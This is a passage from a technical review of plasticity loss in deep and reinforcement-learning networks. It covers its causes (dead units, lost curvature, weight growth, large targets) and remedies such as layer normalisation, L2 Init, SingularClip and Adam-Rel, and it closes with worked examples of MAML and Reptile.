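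*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, a 2024 study by many of the same researchers as Lyle and colleagues' earlier work, provides experimental evidence for this. Networks first learned random targets for images of digits, with a constant added to every target, and then learned new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks did on the second task. Further analysis suggested that they had stored the constant along a single direction that was much larger than the others. The targets stayed fixed during the first task, so their size alone was enough to cause the damage. Layer normalisation reduced the effect but did not remove it.

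*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) uses theory to identify two mechanisms of plasticity loss in reinforcement learning, a loss of rank and a weakening of gradients. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) tested a term in the training objective that rewards a high effective rank. On its own, the term failed to prevent plasticity loss in all four of their benchmarks, three with images and one with a simulated walker, so low rank can contribute to plasticity loss without being its only cause.

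### Lost curvature

Plasticity can also decline while units remain active. Lyle and colleagues tested whether gradient descent itself moves networks to weights from which learning is hard, or whether any movement away from the initial weights has the same effect. They trained one network on a changing objective and moved the weights of a second, identical network in random directions, matching the length of each step to the corresponding training step. They then measured how easily each network's outputs could change in arbitrary directions.

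The largest curvature increased in both the trained network and the randomly moved one, but much faster in the trained network. Only the trained network developed conflicts between inputs, so that reducing the error on one increased it on another. Both networks took steps of the same length, so the distance from the initial weights cannot explain the whole effect. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even a convolutional network wide enough to fill a graphics processor's memory lost some.

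Prakash and colleagues examined the full range of the loss's curvature at the start of each new task. In one benchmark, a network has to distinguish a new pair of image classes in each task. At task 50, the loss still had appreciable curvature in many directions. By task 300, almost all of these directions had become nearly flat, and only a few strongly curved ones remained. They call this spectral collapse. Accuracy at the end of a task was higher when the loss had appreciable curvature in more directions at the start.

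Their explanation uses a simplified network whose outputs change linearly with its weights. Training then shrinks each component of the error independently. After $K$ steps, the fraction left of a component with curvature $\lambda$ is

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^K.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, an error component with curvature 1 practically disappears, but 90% of a component with curvature 0.01 remains. The error in a direction shrinks at least tenfold only if the curvature in that direction is about 0.23 or more. The network can therefore learn a task in 1,000 steps only if little of the initial error lies in directions with lower curvature.

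This also explains how a loss can become too steep in some directions and too flat in others. If the largest curvature rises from 20 to 200, the highest stable learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The minimum curvature a direction needs to be learned fast enough then rises from 0.023 to 0.23. Directions with curvature between those two values used to be learned fast enough but no longer are, even if their own curvature has not changed.

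Prakash and colleagues also prove that, for an infinitely wide version of this simplified network with random weights, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way does not affect how fast the error components shrink. So the shuffled tasks are equally hard for a newly initialized network. If later tasks are harder for a trained network, its earlier training must be responsible.

Combining a penalty on large weights with the reward for high rank preserved plasticity in all four benchmarks. The weight penalty alone failed only on the pairs of image classes. The fourth benchmark is a four-legged robot on ground with changing friction. Grieco and colleagues found that a weight penalty helped PPO in this setting mainly by keeping its exploration wide, so the curvature of the hidden layers may explain less of the robot result than of the image results. The theory doesn't cover reinforcement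 learning because it leaves out the moving policy and value targets.

### A lasting mark of early data

The networks in these experiments struggle to fit new data. By contrast, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that fit new data well but generalise poorly from it. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a dataset, altering the data during the first 1,000 and using the full, correct dataset for the rest. In one version the dataset started small and grew, in another the experimenters gradually corrected wrong labels, and in the third the incorrect labels changed on every pass. These early alterations barely affected final accuracy on the training images but clearly lowered it on unseen images.

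One hypothesis is that networks reuse old features, called legacy features, when these are good enough, even if better ones are available. To test this, researchers trained networks on data with a fixed share of altered examples and then on the correct data. To measure how useful the old features were, they froze them after the first stage and trained only a new output layer on the correct data. Features that gave about 30% accuracy in this test did little harm to the final network, while features that gave about 60% caused a marked drop in its performance. This suggests that networks replace nearly useless features but keep mediocre ones.

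This is evidence against dead units as the main cause in this case, because if they were, the networks with the least useful features should have adapted worst. Low rank doesn't fit either, because the networks that generalised poorly relied on more directions in their representation, perhaps using many mediocre features in place of a few good ones. The result implies that finetuning a policy on a closely related context may be riskier than finetuning it on an unrelated one. In the maze, a feature that detects "a wall on the left at this spot" may work well enough in a similar layout to prevent the network from learning a more general one.

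The outputs of the damaged classifiers were still good on the training images. Igl and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce those outputs, without access to the true labels, and the new networks generalised as well as if the data had never been altered. Their method for reinforcement learning, ITER (Iterated Relearning), applies this repeatedly:

1. Train the policy and critic as usual.
2. Create a new policy and critic with random weights.
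3. Train the new networks to match the old ones' action probabilities and value estimates, while also training them on the reward. The weight on matching falls to zero by the end of this phase.
4. Discard the old networks and continue with the new ones.

In practice, the new networks learn from the same batches of experience as the old ones, so the method needs no extra interaction with the environment. In a game where the agent crosses a chain of up to four rooms, ITER improved PPO's return, especially in the longer chains. It also raised average performance on unseen levels of six Procgen games. In one of them, Climber, it improved performance on unseen levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if the new networks had better features. These experiments applied ITER within a single training run, so they don't show how much it would help before a change of context.

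In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe a more severe failure. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience so strongly that later learning suffers. They let a SAC agent collect 100 data points in a four-legged running task, updated its weights 100,000 times on that data, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

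A second experiment separated the effects of the network from those of its data. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first agent's stored experience improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The stored experience was good enough to learn from, so the first agent's problem was not simply a failure to explore. Resetting networks' weights at intervals helped even when the weights returned to their original initial values, so those values were not the cause. Resetting Adam's averages made almost no difference, which suggests that the optimiser problem Lyle and colleagues found was not the main cause here.

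Pretraining a policy for a very long time on a few contexts is a milder version of making 100,000 updates on 100 data points, which few people would do. Primacy bias is an effect that several mechanisms could produce. Klein and colleagues note that researchers have since moved from the general idea of early overfitting to things they can measure, such as dead units, weight growth and loss of rank.

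### Separate causes whose remedies add up

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss* starts from the possibility that plasticity loss has no single cause. It first identifies two harmful properties of a learning problem, the size of the targets and how suddenly they change. In one experiment, networks memorised random labels for photographs, and the experimenters replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time. They replaced smaller shares more often to keep the total amount of change equal. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% led to a rapid decline.

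The study then examines a small network after all the labels change. At first, the network mainly becomes less confident in its old answers. In this phase, the updates are large and tend to push a first-layer unit's input up for every image or down for every image, so many units end up on for all images or off for all of them. Once the network starts to learn the new labels, the updates become more varied and some of the units recover.

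Units that are permanently on, which the study calls zombie units, are also a problem. They still receive gradients, but a layer of them can compute only what a linear layer can. Counts of dead units do not include them, and replacing ReLU with a function that never goes completely flat does not prevent them.

Weight growth increases the curvature of the loss. It also harms training when some layers grow faster than others, because the same learning rate is then too large for one layer and too small for another.

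| Cause | Effect on the network | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the inputs to units | Units switch off permanently or become linear | Layer normalisation before each activation function |
| Growing weights | Sharper curvature and uneven learning between layers | A penalty on large weights |
| Large targets | One shared direction dominates the features | Predicting probabilities for a range of values |

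The remedy for large targets is to have the critic output probabilities over a grid of possible values instead of a single value. If the grid has points at 0, 10 and 20, the network represents a target of 13 as a probability of 0.7 on 10 and 0.3 on 20. Its outputs stay between 0 and 1 however large the values become. In a simple task with a discount factor of 0.99, where the values approached 100, this appeared to remove the loss of plasticity completely, which layer normalisation alone had not done. With a discount factor of 0, however, the new output made the network so confident that changing its answers produced a spike in the loss. Mixing a little uniform probability into the targets helped.

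Layer normalisation and the weight penalty worked better together than either did alone. With both, three kinds of image network learned series of 20 changing tasks, and their accuracy tended to rise from task to task. Methods that directly target the shape of the loss, including an optimiser that takes curvature into account, did not consistently beat this combination.

The benefits added up less clearly in reinforcement learning. On 57 Atari games, layer normalisation modestly improved two agents that already predicted distributions of returns, but the weight penalty interfered with their learning. Layer normalisation also helped SAC in most simulated control tasks. A penalty that preserves plasticity can also limit the policy's performance, and the best combination for a classifier may not be the best for a policy.

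### Where the rigidity sits

In the warm-start experiment by Berariu and colleagues, the gap closed only when they gave new random weights to all but the first few layers. Keeping those layers did not speed up training. Juliani and Ash similarly found that replacing the last layer did not restore learning.

Nikishin and colleagues found that the best layers to reset varied between agents. For one Atari agent, resetting only the last of five layers worked best. For an agent that learned control tasks from images, resetting the last three of seven layers was slightly better than resetting only the last one. They suspect that good features are harder to relearn in Atari, so an agent loses more when a reset destroys them. If so, the best layer to reset depends on how valuable the old features are as well as how rigid they have become.

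*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and colleagues) suggests that when an agent learns from images, the harmful loss of plasticity is in the critic rather than in the layers that process the images. In one experiment, the image layers came from a network trained on ordinary photographs and were kept frozen. Randomly altering the agent's images still improved learning by a wide margin. Because the frozen layers could not change, the improvement must have come from the policy or the critic. The study's other experiments, on active units and newly injected weights, pointed to the critic.

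The timing of image alterations also mattered. Once they had restored the critic's plasticity early in training, the agent no longer needed them. If they began too late, the critic did not recover. But injecting new weights did help such a critic, so the damage lasted only as long as training continued with the old weights.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that most plasticity loss occurs early in training. A policy has usually been through this phase before finetuning starts, so an intervention that begins only then may come too late to prevent the loss.

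Most of the evidence that the critic causes plasticity loss comes from off-policy methods, which train the critic heavily on its own shifting estimates. In PPO, Grieco and colleagues traced similar symptoms to the policy, where a narrow action distribution was enough to produce steep curvature. So it is reasonable to check the critic first in an off-policy agent, but not in every agent.

### How much is established

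Some steps in these explanations are mathematically certain. A ReLU unit that never fires receives no gradient, and larger weights reduce the effective learning rate of a fully normalised network. Controlled experiments support several other steps, such as the claims that large targets do harm and that mediocre features survive. It is less clear that "rigid representation" refers to a single condition.

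Prakash and colleagues argue that dead units, low rank and large weights are all aspects of lost curvature. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss* gives some support to the idea that different routes to plasticity loss lead to a common end state. In networks that had lost plasticity in different ways, the gradients for different inputs had become similar in structure, with much of their overlap confined to a few directions. But lost curvature is close to a restatement of the problem. In the simplified network, a slow direction is defined as one in which training removes little error within the budget. Knowing that a network has many slow directions helps to predict that it will learn badly, but it doesn't explain what made them slow. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim about lost curvature as empirical.

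Correlations have not settled whether large weights cause plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues rejected weight size as a general cause in 2023 because its correlation with plasticity changed sign between problems. The 2024 study shows how such a test can miss a real cause. Growing weights reduce plasticity, but once most units are dead, no gradient reaches the weights and they stop growing. The networks that have lost the most plasticity may then have smaller weights than networks that have lost less.

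Igl and colleagues' classifiers also make it hard to settle on a single explanation, since they could still fit their training data and used more feature directions, not fewer. *AltNet* (December 2025) still described the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown, and used an agent's performance as a stand-in for its plasticity. "Rigid representation" is therefore better understood as a summary of symptoms with several possible causes. Most of the controlled tests used image classifiers or agents that learned a single task, and nobody has established which of these causes matters most when a trained policy moves to a new context.

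## Training the first policy so that it stays adaptable

During the first round of training, nobody knows which of these causes will matter in the next context, so the available safeguards are general ones, such as normalising activations, limiting the weights and training on more contexts. Most take little extra compute, but much of the evidence for them is about stable training rather than finetuning a policy later.

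### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's activation functions, separately for each state. If the inputs $a_1, \dots, a_H$ have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, unit $i$ receives

$$\hat{a}_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{a_i - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training adjusts $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$. Suppose a change in the data has pushed the inputs of four ReLU units to −1, −3, −5 and −7, so that none of them fires. Their mean is −4 and their standard deviation about 2.24. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, normalisation turns them into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and two units fire again.

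With layer normalisation, a unit whose input is always the lowest in its layer would still output zero, but its weights can receive a gradient because its input affects the layer's mean and variance, and therefore the other units' outputs. Klein and colleagues report that such gradients can revive dead units, but they conclude that nobody has established which of layer normalisation's effects makes it work.

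Layer normalisation takes little computation and adds two trainable numbers per unit, but its effects vary between environments. According to the same survey, it substantially improves SAC on a simulated dog, where it stabilises very large gradients, but harms performance on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. Weights grow more on Meta-World, which reduces the effective learning rate in a normalised network. That might explain the harm, but the survey doesn't test this explanation. On Bordne and Biedenkapp's noisy control tasks, layer normalisation raised SAC's final return on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest one.

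### Two penalties on the weights

An ordinary weight penalty adds $\lambda \|\theta\|^2$ to the loss and pulls every weight towards zero. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) introduced L2 Init, which instead adds $\lambda \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ and pulls each weight towards its initial value in $\theta_0$. Both penalties limit weight growth, and L2 Init also keeps the network closer to its initial weights, which were easy to train.

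Suppose a weight started at 0.5 and has reached 2, and training uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$. The ordinary penalty contributes a gradient of $2\lambda w = 0.04$, and L2 Init contributes $2\lambda(w - 0.5) = 0.03$. How the weight then changes depends on how much the task's loss rises as the weight moves away from 2, which the table describes by the curvature of the loss around that value.

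| Situation | Ordinary penalty | L2 Init |
|---|---|---|
| After one step, with no gradient from the task | 1.996 | 1.997 |
| After 1,000 steps, with no gradient from the task | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Final value if the task needs the weight a little (curvature 0.02) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Final value if the task needs it a lot (curvature 1) | 1.96 | 1.97 |

Both penalties barely move weights that matter to the task. They differ mainly in their effect on weights that no longer matter. The ordinary penalty shrinks these towards zero, where they pass on almost no signal, while L2 Init gradually returns them to their random starting values. In effect, L2 Init resets unused weights smoothly without having to identify them. The 2023 study found that L2 Init reduced plasticity loss significantly more than the ordinary penalty did on series of supervised tasks. Both penalties also helped in all of Juliani and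 Ash's maze conditions.

L2 Init requires a stored copy of the initial weights, and both penalties require choosing $\lambda$. With Adam, adding the ordinary L2 penalty to the loss differs from shrinking the weights directly after each step, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the gradient of the rest of the loss.

L2 Init pulls each weight back to its own starting value, which may be needlessly strict because the initial values carry no information about the task. Wasserstein regularisation, one of the remedies that failed on push-wall, sorts the current and initial weights by size before comparing them. If two weights that started at 0.5 and 2 swap values, L2 Init adds $4.5\lambda$ to the loss and the Wasserstein penalty adds nothing. Weight clipping only changes weights that go beyond a fixed multiple of the range used at initialisation.

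### Spectral methods and SingularClip

The singular values of a weight matrix are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$. A spectral penalty adds a term such as $(\sigma_{\max}^k - 1)^2$ to the loss for each layer, where $k$ sets how steeply the penalty rises. Both keep gradients from exploding as they pass through many layers.

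In *SingularClip* (August 2026), Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand argue that small singular values in the weight matrices also cause plasticity loss. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's transposed weight matrix, so if the new task's gradient lies in a direction with a singular value of 0.01, only a hundredth of it reaches the earlier layers. Training on old tasks tends to strengthen the directions those tasks used, which may not be the ones a new task needs.

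SingularClip computes the singular values of every weight matrix at regular intervals and moves any that lie outside the range from $1/c$ to $c$ to the nearest limit. Among all matrices with singular values in that range, the result is the closest to the original. For a matrix with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.01, the methods compare as follows:

| Treatment | New singular values | Largest divided by smallest |
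|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0.01 | 400 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.25, 0.0025 | 400 |
| SingularClip, $c = 4$ | 4, 1, 0.25 | 16 |
| SingularClip, $c = 2$ | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 |

To test whether uneven singular values slow learning, the team initialised networks with some singular values equal to 1 and the rest near 0.00001, keeping the overall size of the weights constant. Networks with fewer large values needed more steps to fit a set of handwritten digits. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the imbalance was extreme. The accompanying theorem, for a two-layer linear network, gives a minimum learning time that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio in the last column. In the simplest case, raising the ratio from 10 to 10,000 makes that minimum four times as long.

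On five series of image tasks, with 30 runs each, SingularClip outperformed normalisation alone, full resets, a spectral penalty and three other methods. The score was average training accuracy over each task, which rewards fast learning. Kastner and colleagues clipped once per task, when the data changed. Someone training a policy for an unknown future context can't time the clipping this way during training, but could clip once just before finetuning.

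The tests on simulated control used fixed intervals of 200,000 environment steps. With one weight update per step, plain SAC with layer normalisation beat both clipping and full resets. With four or eight updates per step, agents with either intervention gained much more from the extra updates than plain SAC. Clipping beat resets at every setting. Clipping also replaced the resets in BRO, a stronger agent that normally relies on resets. This improved returns for about the first 800,000 steps, and then the two versions performed similarly. None of these agents moved to a new context.

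The computation took 51 milliseconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix on a modern graphics card, which is negligible at such long intervals. Clipping only the large singular values also gave strong gains on the image tasks, though smaller than those from clipping both the large and the small ones. Clipping only the small ones left performance close to that of an untreated network, because the weights kept growing.

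### Activation functions

CReLU gives every unit two outputs:

$$\text{CReLU}(x) = \big[\max(0, x),\ \max(0, -x)\big].$$

For an input of −0.6, a ReLU outputs 0 and CReLU outputs 0 and 0.6, so the unit still responds to negative inputs. Because CReLU has two outputs per unit, the next layer needs twice as many incoming weights. If the input is always positive, the outputs are $x$ and 0, and the unit is linear. CReLU therefore prevents dead units but not the permanently active ones described earlier.

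Deep Fourier features give each unit two outputs, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. When one is flat, the other is at its steepest, so some gradient can always pass. In other proposals, the shape of the activation function is learned during training. Klein and colleagues conclude that such functions can reduce the number of dead units and improve gradients, but that plasticity loss still occurs with many of them.

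*Load Balancing Neurons* (November 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, in networks with batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's inputs across a batch of examples) and a weight penalty. The choice of benchmark mattered more than the choice of activation function. With all three functions, the networks lost plasticity when they had to learn a growing number of image classes, but lost little on a series of two-class tasks.

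### Adam's old averages

Adam's running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, both start at zero, so Adam corrects them before each update:

$$u_t = \frac{m_t / (1 - \beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t / (1 - \beta_2^t)} + \epsilon}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \, u_t.$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly each average discounts older values, and $t$ counts the updates since training began. Late in training the corrections have almost no effect, so they no longer prevent the oversized updates that made the digit classifier in the previous section diverge.

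In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) proposed Adam-Rel, which resets only the counter $t$ whenever the training objective changes. This keeps both averages but makes the corrections take effect again. Another remedy is to set $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to the same value. The update then cannot exceed the learning rate (apart from rounding), because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The table gives update sizes as multiples of the learning rate, assuming a long period of constant gradients beforehand.

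| After the change of objective | Adam, usual settings | Adam-Rel | Adam, both values 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient becomes vastly larger, 1st step | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Gradient becomes vastly larger, 10th step | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Gradient stays the same, 1st step | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Gradient stays the same, 10th step | 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

Adam-Rel thus acts as a temporary cut in the learning rate when the gradient has not jumped. On a set of ten Atari games, value-based agents with Adam-Rel reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam and 23.5% for a version that also erased the averages. Erasing the averages hurt PPO even more in Craftax, a survival game, because PPO makes only a few updates on each batch of experience before collecting the next. Equal values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ made no significant difference to PPO there. On the four-legged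 robot in changing friction, Grieco and colleagues found that equal values delayed PPO's collapse but did not prevent it. Both changes protect against oversized updates without adding computation, but they cannot restore features or exploration.

### Learning-rate schedules

In a normalised network, weight growth lowers the effective learning rate on a schedule that nobody chose, sometimes almost to zero before the network has finished learning. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, remove this hidden schedule with Normalize-and-Project. It adds normalisation layers and keeps rescaling each weight matrix to a fixed size $\rho$:

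$$W \leftarrow \rho \, \frac{W}{\|W\|}.$$

The effective learning rate then changes only when the experimenter changes it. The method made networks more robust on artificial tests of plasticity loss and on Atari games, whether agents trained on one game or several in sequence. Some agents may need the decay that the method removes, and Klein and colleagues note that a simple linear schedule can replace it.

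A low learning rate at the end of pretraining helps the policy converge, but it is a poor starting rate for finetuning on a new context. The learning rate schedule should be saved with the weights so that whoever finetunes the policy knows how far the rate fell and can raise it.

### How many contexts, and when to stop

Training on more contexts reduces the pressure on the network to specialise. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained SAC agents on either 10 or 50 Meta-World tasks at once. Large networks trained on few tasks showed signs of reduced plasticity, while networks of similar size trained on more tasks stayed adaptable. Each task received two million steps, so the 50-task agents trained for five times as many steps in total.

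The study inferred plasticity from measurements during multi-task training, so it doesn't show how many tasks are needed for later finetuning to succeed. It also found that enlarging the critic improved returns much more than enlarging the policy. Someone who enlarges the critic but trains on only a handful of contexts may be building the kind of network most at risk of losing plasticity.

The training return is a poor guide to when to stop training, as Huang and colleagues' maze experiment showed. A better method is to save the network at intervals, finetune each saved copy briefly on held-out contexts, and choose the copy that then scores highest. For example, copies saved after 2, 5 and 10 million steps might score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.81 on the training mazes, and 0.66, 0.74 and 0.63 after a short finetuning run on new ones. The copy from 5 million steps would be the best starting point,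 even though the copy from 10 million steps scores slightly higher on the training mazes.

### Unseen contexts and later learning

A policy can do well in an unseen context without being able to learn much more there. Suppose method A gives a return of 0.60 in new mazes before finetuning and 0.65 after, while method B gives 0.45 before and 0.80 after. Method A is better for a robot that will run unchanged, but method B is better if the robot will keep training. If a study reports only the returns before finetuning, readers who plan to finetune would choose the wrong method.

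A remedy can help a network fit new training data without helping it generalise. SingularClip's image results measure only how quickly networks fit their training data, and three of the five series used random labels, which have no pattern to generalise. In Juliani and Ash's shuffled mazes, layer normalisation helped only on the training mazes. Tests of a remedy should therefore measure performance on unseen contexts before finetuning, on the new training contexts after it, and on further contexts that neither stage used.

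### How the remedies compare

Klein and colleagues surveyed about 50 methods and found that general regularisation, such as layer normalisation and weight penalties, often beats methods designed for plasticity. They based this conclusion on published studies that used different agents, environments and amounts of tuning. They ran no new experiments to compare the methods under the same conditions.

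Part of the survey's argument is a count of the methods used in successful agents. Of six published combinations, four use layer normalisation, three use full resets and two use an ordinary weight penalty. The count shows which methods researchers adopted, but each agent might have done as well without one of them. The survey acknowledges that nobody can yet predict which remedy will suit a given environment, and recommends starting with layer normalisation and spectral normalisation, then adding partial resets if those are not enough.

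The newest comparison, in *Load Balancing Neurons*, tests several older remedies under the same conditions, on a long series of two-class image tasks (10 runs) and on a single problem with a growing number of classes (15 runs). Continual backpropagation, like ReDo, re-randomises little-used units.

| Remedy | Series of two-class tasks | Growing number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and perturb | Much better than no remedy | Worse than a fresh start |
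| L2 Init | Better than no remedy | Best of the older remedies |
| ReDo | Worst of the remedies | Worse than no remedy |
| Continual backpropagation | Improved after about 500 tasks | About equal to a fresh start |
| Batch normalisation and weight penalty | High accuracy throughout | Part of every network |
| The same with load balancing | Higher still | Better than a fresh start |

Load balancing, the paper's own method, adjusts firing thresholds in steps of 0.001 after each batch. The good results of L2 Init and of batch normalisation with a weight penalty fit the survey's conclusion. Load balancing is an exception, since it was designed for plasticity and improved on the general methods. SingularClip is a similar exception because it outperformed plain normalisation. However, both methods were added to networks that already had normalisation, so they are better seen as supplements to general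 regularisation than as replacements for it.

On six Atari games, with five seeds each, an agent with layer normalisation and load balancing scored highest in four games and tied for highest in the other two. Layer normalisation alone gave no clear gain over the original agent in three of the six games. Each of these agents also learned only one game.

### A default recipe

The following settings are a reasonable starting point, though none of these studies tested the whole combination on policies that were later finetuned on a new context.

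1. Put layer normalisation before each activation function in the policy and critic. Run a comparison without it, because it can do harm.
2. Add L2 Init and try several strengths, including zero. The policy and critic may need different ones.
3. Keep Adam's averages, and reset its step counter when the training objective changes abruptly.
4. If actions are continuous, log the width $\sigma$ of the action distribution and set a lower limit for it.
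5. Train on as many contexts as the budget allows, save the network at intervals, and choose a copy by finetuning it on reserved contexts.
6. Consider SingularClip if the agent makes many updates per environment step.

A penalty is probably too strong if the policy learns its first contexts more slowly than an unpenalised one and levels off at lower performance. The best check is to weaken the penalty in stages. With one update per step, SAC's return kept rising as Kastner and colleagues widened SingularClip's range, so even the widest range they tried was too strict. With eight updates per step, the return peaked at $c = 4$. Other warning signs are weights that barely move from their initial values while the loss is still high, and a critic whose estimates stay well below the returns the policy collects. With periodic clipping, the return may also drop after each clip and fail to recover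 before the next.

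## Meta-learning a starting point for finetuning

Normalisation and weight penalties protect later learning indirectly, by limiting how the first round of training changes the weights. Meta-learning optimises for later learning directly. While training the first policy, the experimenter repeatedly adapts it to one context for a short time, measures the adapted policy's performance, and changes the starting weights so that the next adaptation works better.

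*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known method of this kind. MAML produces an ordinary set of weights that can be finetuned in the usual way.

### How MAML trains a policy

With mazes as the contexts, one round of MAML goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of mazes.
2. Run the policy with the starting weights $\theta$ in each maze for a few episodes (complete attempts), recording observations, moves and rewards.
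3. For each maze separately, compute a policy gradient from its episodes and take one step. This inner loop gives every maze its own adapted weights $\theta_i'$.
4. Run each adapted policy in its maze and collect new episodes.
5. Change $\theta$ so that the return in the new episodes rises, summed over the mazes. This is the outer loop. Then discard the adapted weights and begin again.

The second collection is necessary because episodes from the starting policy don't show how well the adapted one performs. If $L_i$ is the negative of the expected return in context $i$ and $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate, the objective is

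$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i'), \qquad \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta).$$

Ordinary joint training on many contexts minimises $\sum_i L_i(\theta)$. MAML instead evaluates the loss after one gradient step, so the starting policy can be poor in every maze as long as one step makes it good.

To improve $\theta$, MAML has to work out how a change in the starting weights affects the loss after the inner step. By the chain rule, the gradient for context $i$ is

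$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = (I - \alpha H_i)\, \nabla L_i(\theta_i'),$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of $L_i$ at the starting weights. The last factor is an ordinary gradient, computed at the adapted weights. The factor in brackets contains the second derivatives, and it describes how much of a shift in the starting weights survives the inner step. MAML never builds the full Hessian, because it only needs the Hessian's product with one vector, which costs an extra backward pass through the network.

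The method needs a lot of experience. In most of Finn and colleagues' running tasks, each round used 40 contexts, with 20 episodes of up to 200 time steps in each context per gradient step. If the second collection is as large as the first, the total is at most 320,000 time steps per round and 160 million over the maximum of 500 rounds. Collecting this much makes sense only if the policy will face many new contexts later, or if experience in them is hard to get.

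### Two tasks and one weight

Suppose we want to meta-learn a starting value for a network's single weight $\theta$, given two tasks with losses $0.5\,\theta^2$ and $2(\theta - 1)^2$. The losses are minimized at 0 and 1, and the second has four times the curvature of the first. The inner loop takes one gradient step with step size $\alpha = 0.2$.

Joint training converges to $\theta = 0.8$, where the two gradients, $\theta$ and $4(\theta - 1)$, sum to zero. This point is close to the solution of the steeper task, and the total loss there is $0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40$.

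For MAML, what counts is where one step leads. On the first task, the step takes the weight from $\theta$ to $0.8\,\theta$. On the second, it shrinks the distance to the solution from $\theta - 1$ to $0.2(\theta - 1)$. The total loss after the step is therefore

$$0.5(0.8\,\theta)^2 + 2\big(0.2(\theta - 1)\big)^2 = 0.32\,\theta^2 + 0.08(\theta - 1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 0.2$. Before adaptation this is a much worse starting point than 0.8, with a total loss of 1.30 against 0.40. After one step it is better, with 0.064 against 0.208.

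MAML starts near the solution of the shallow task because one step nearly solves the steep task from anywhere. This follows from the second-derivative factor, which equals $1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$ for the shallow task and $1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0.2$ for the steep one. Moving the start by 0.1 therefore moves the adapted weight by 0.08 on the shallow task but only 0.02 on the steep one. At $\theta = 0.2$, the gradients after the inner step are 0.16 and −0.64. Multiplying them by their factors gives 0.128 and −0.128, which cancel.

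The advantage fades with more steps. Each step removes 20% of the remaining distance on the first task and 80% on the second, wherever training began, so both starting points reach a loss of practically zero on both tasks. The weight is exactly as trainable at 0.8 as at 0.2, and MAML has only given it a better starting value. A real network's curvature depends on its weights, so MAML could also make a real network easier to train. But its objective only measures performance after the inner loop, which is usually a few steps long, so a method can achieve fast adaptation without lasting trainability.

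### Reptile and other shortcuts

First-order MAML omits the second derivatives and uses the gradient at the adapted weights unchanged. Finn and colleagues tested it on MiniImageNet, a photograph dataset, where a network has to distinguish five unfamiliar classes after seeing a few labelled examples of each. With one example per class, first-order MAML reached 48.1% accuracy and full MAML reached 48.7%. With five examples, the two were practically equal. The first-order version made the network computation about 33% faster.

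Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed an even simpler method called Reptile. It draws a task, trains on it for $k$ ordinary steps to reach weights $\tilde\theta$, and moves the starting weights part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta).$$

With $k = 1$, Reptile is the same as joint training. With more steps, the starting point depends less on how steep each task's loss is and more on where its solution lies. In the example, Reptile's starting point is 0.8 for $k = 1$ and about 0.6 for $k = 5$, and it approaches 0.5, halfway between the two solutions, as $k$ grows.

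| Method | Starting weight | Loss before adaptation | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 | 0.0037 |
| Reptile, $k = 5$ | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.127 | 0.0021 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.100 | 0.0014 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 | 0.0002 |

Nichol and colleagues point out that full MAML is poorly suited to tasks that need many inner steps, because it has to differentiate through every one. Finetuning a policy can take millions of updates. Reptile can run a longer inner loop with less compute, but running millions of updates for each change to the starting weights would still be impractical.

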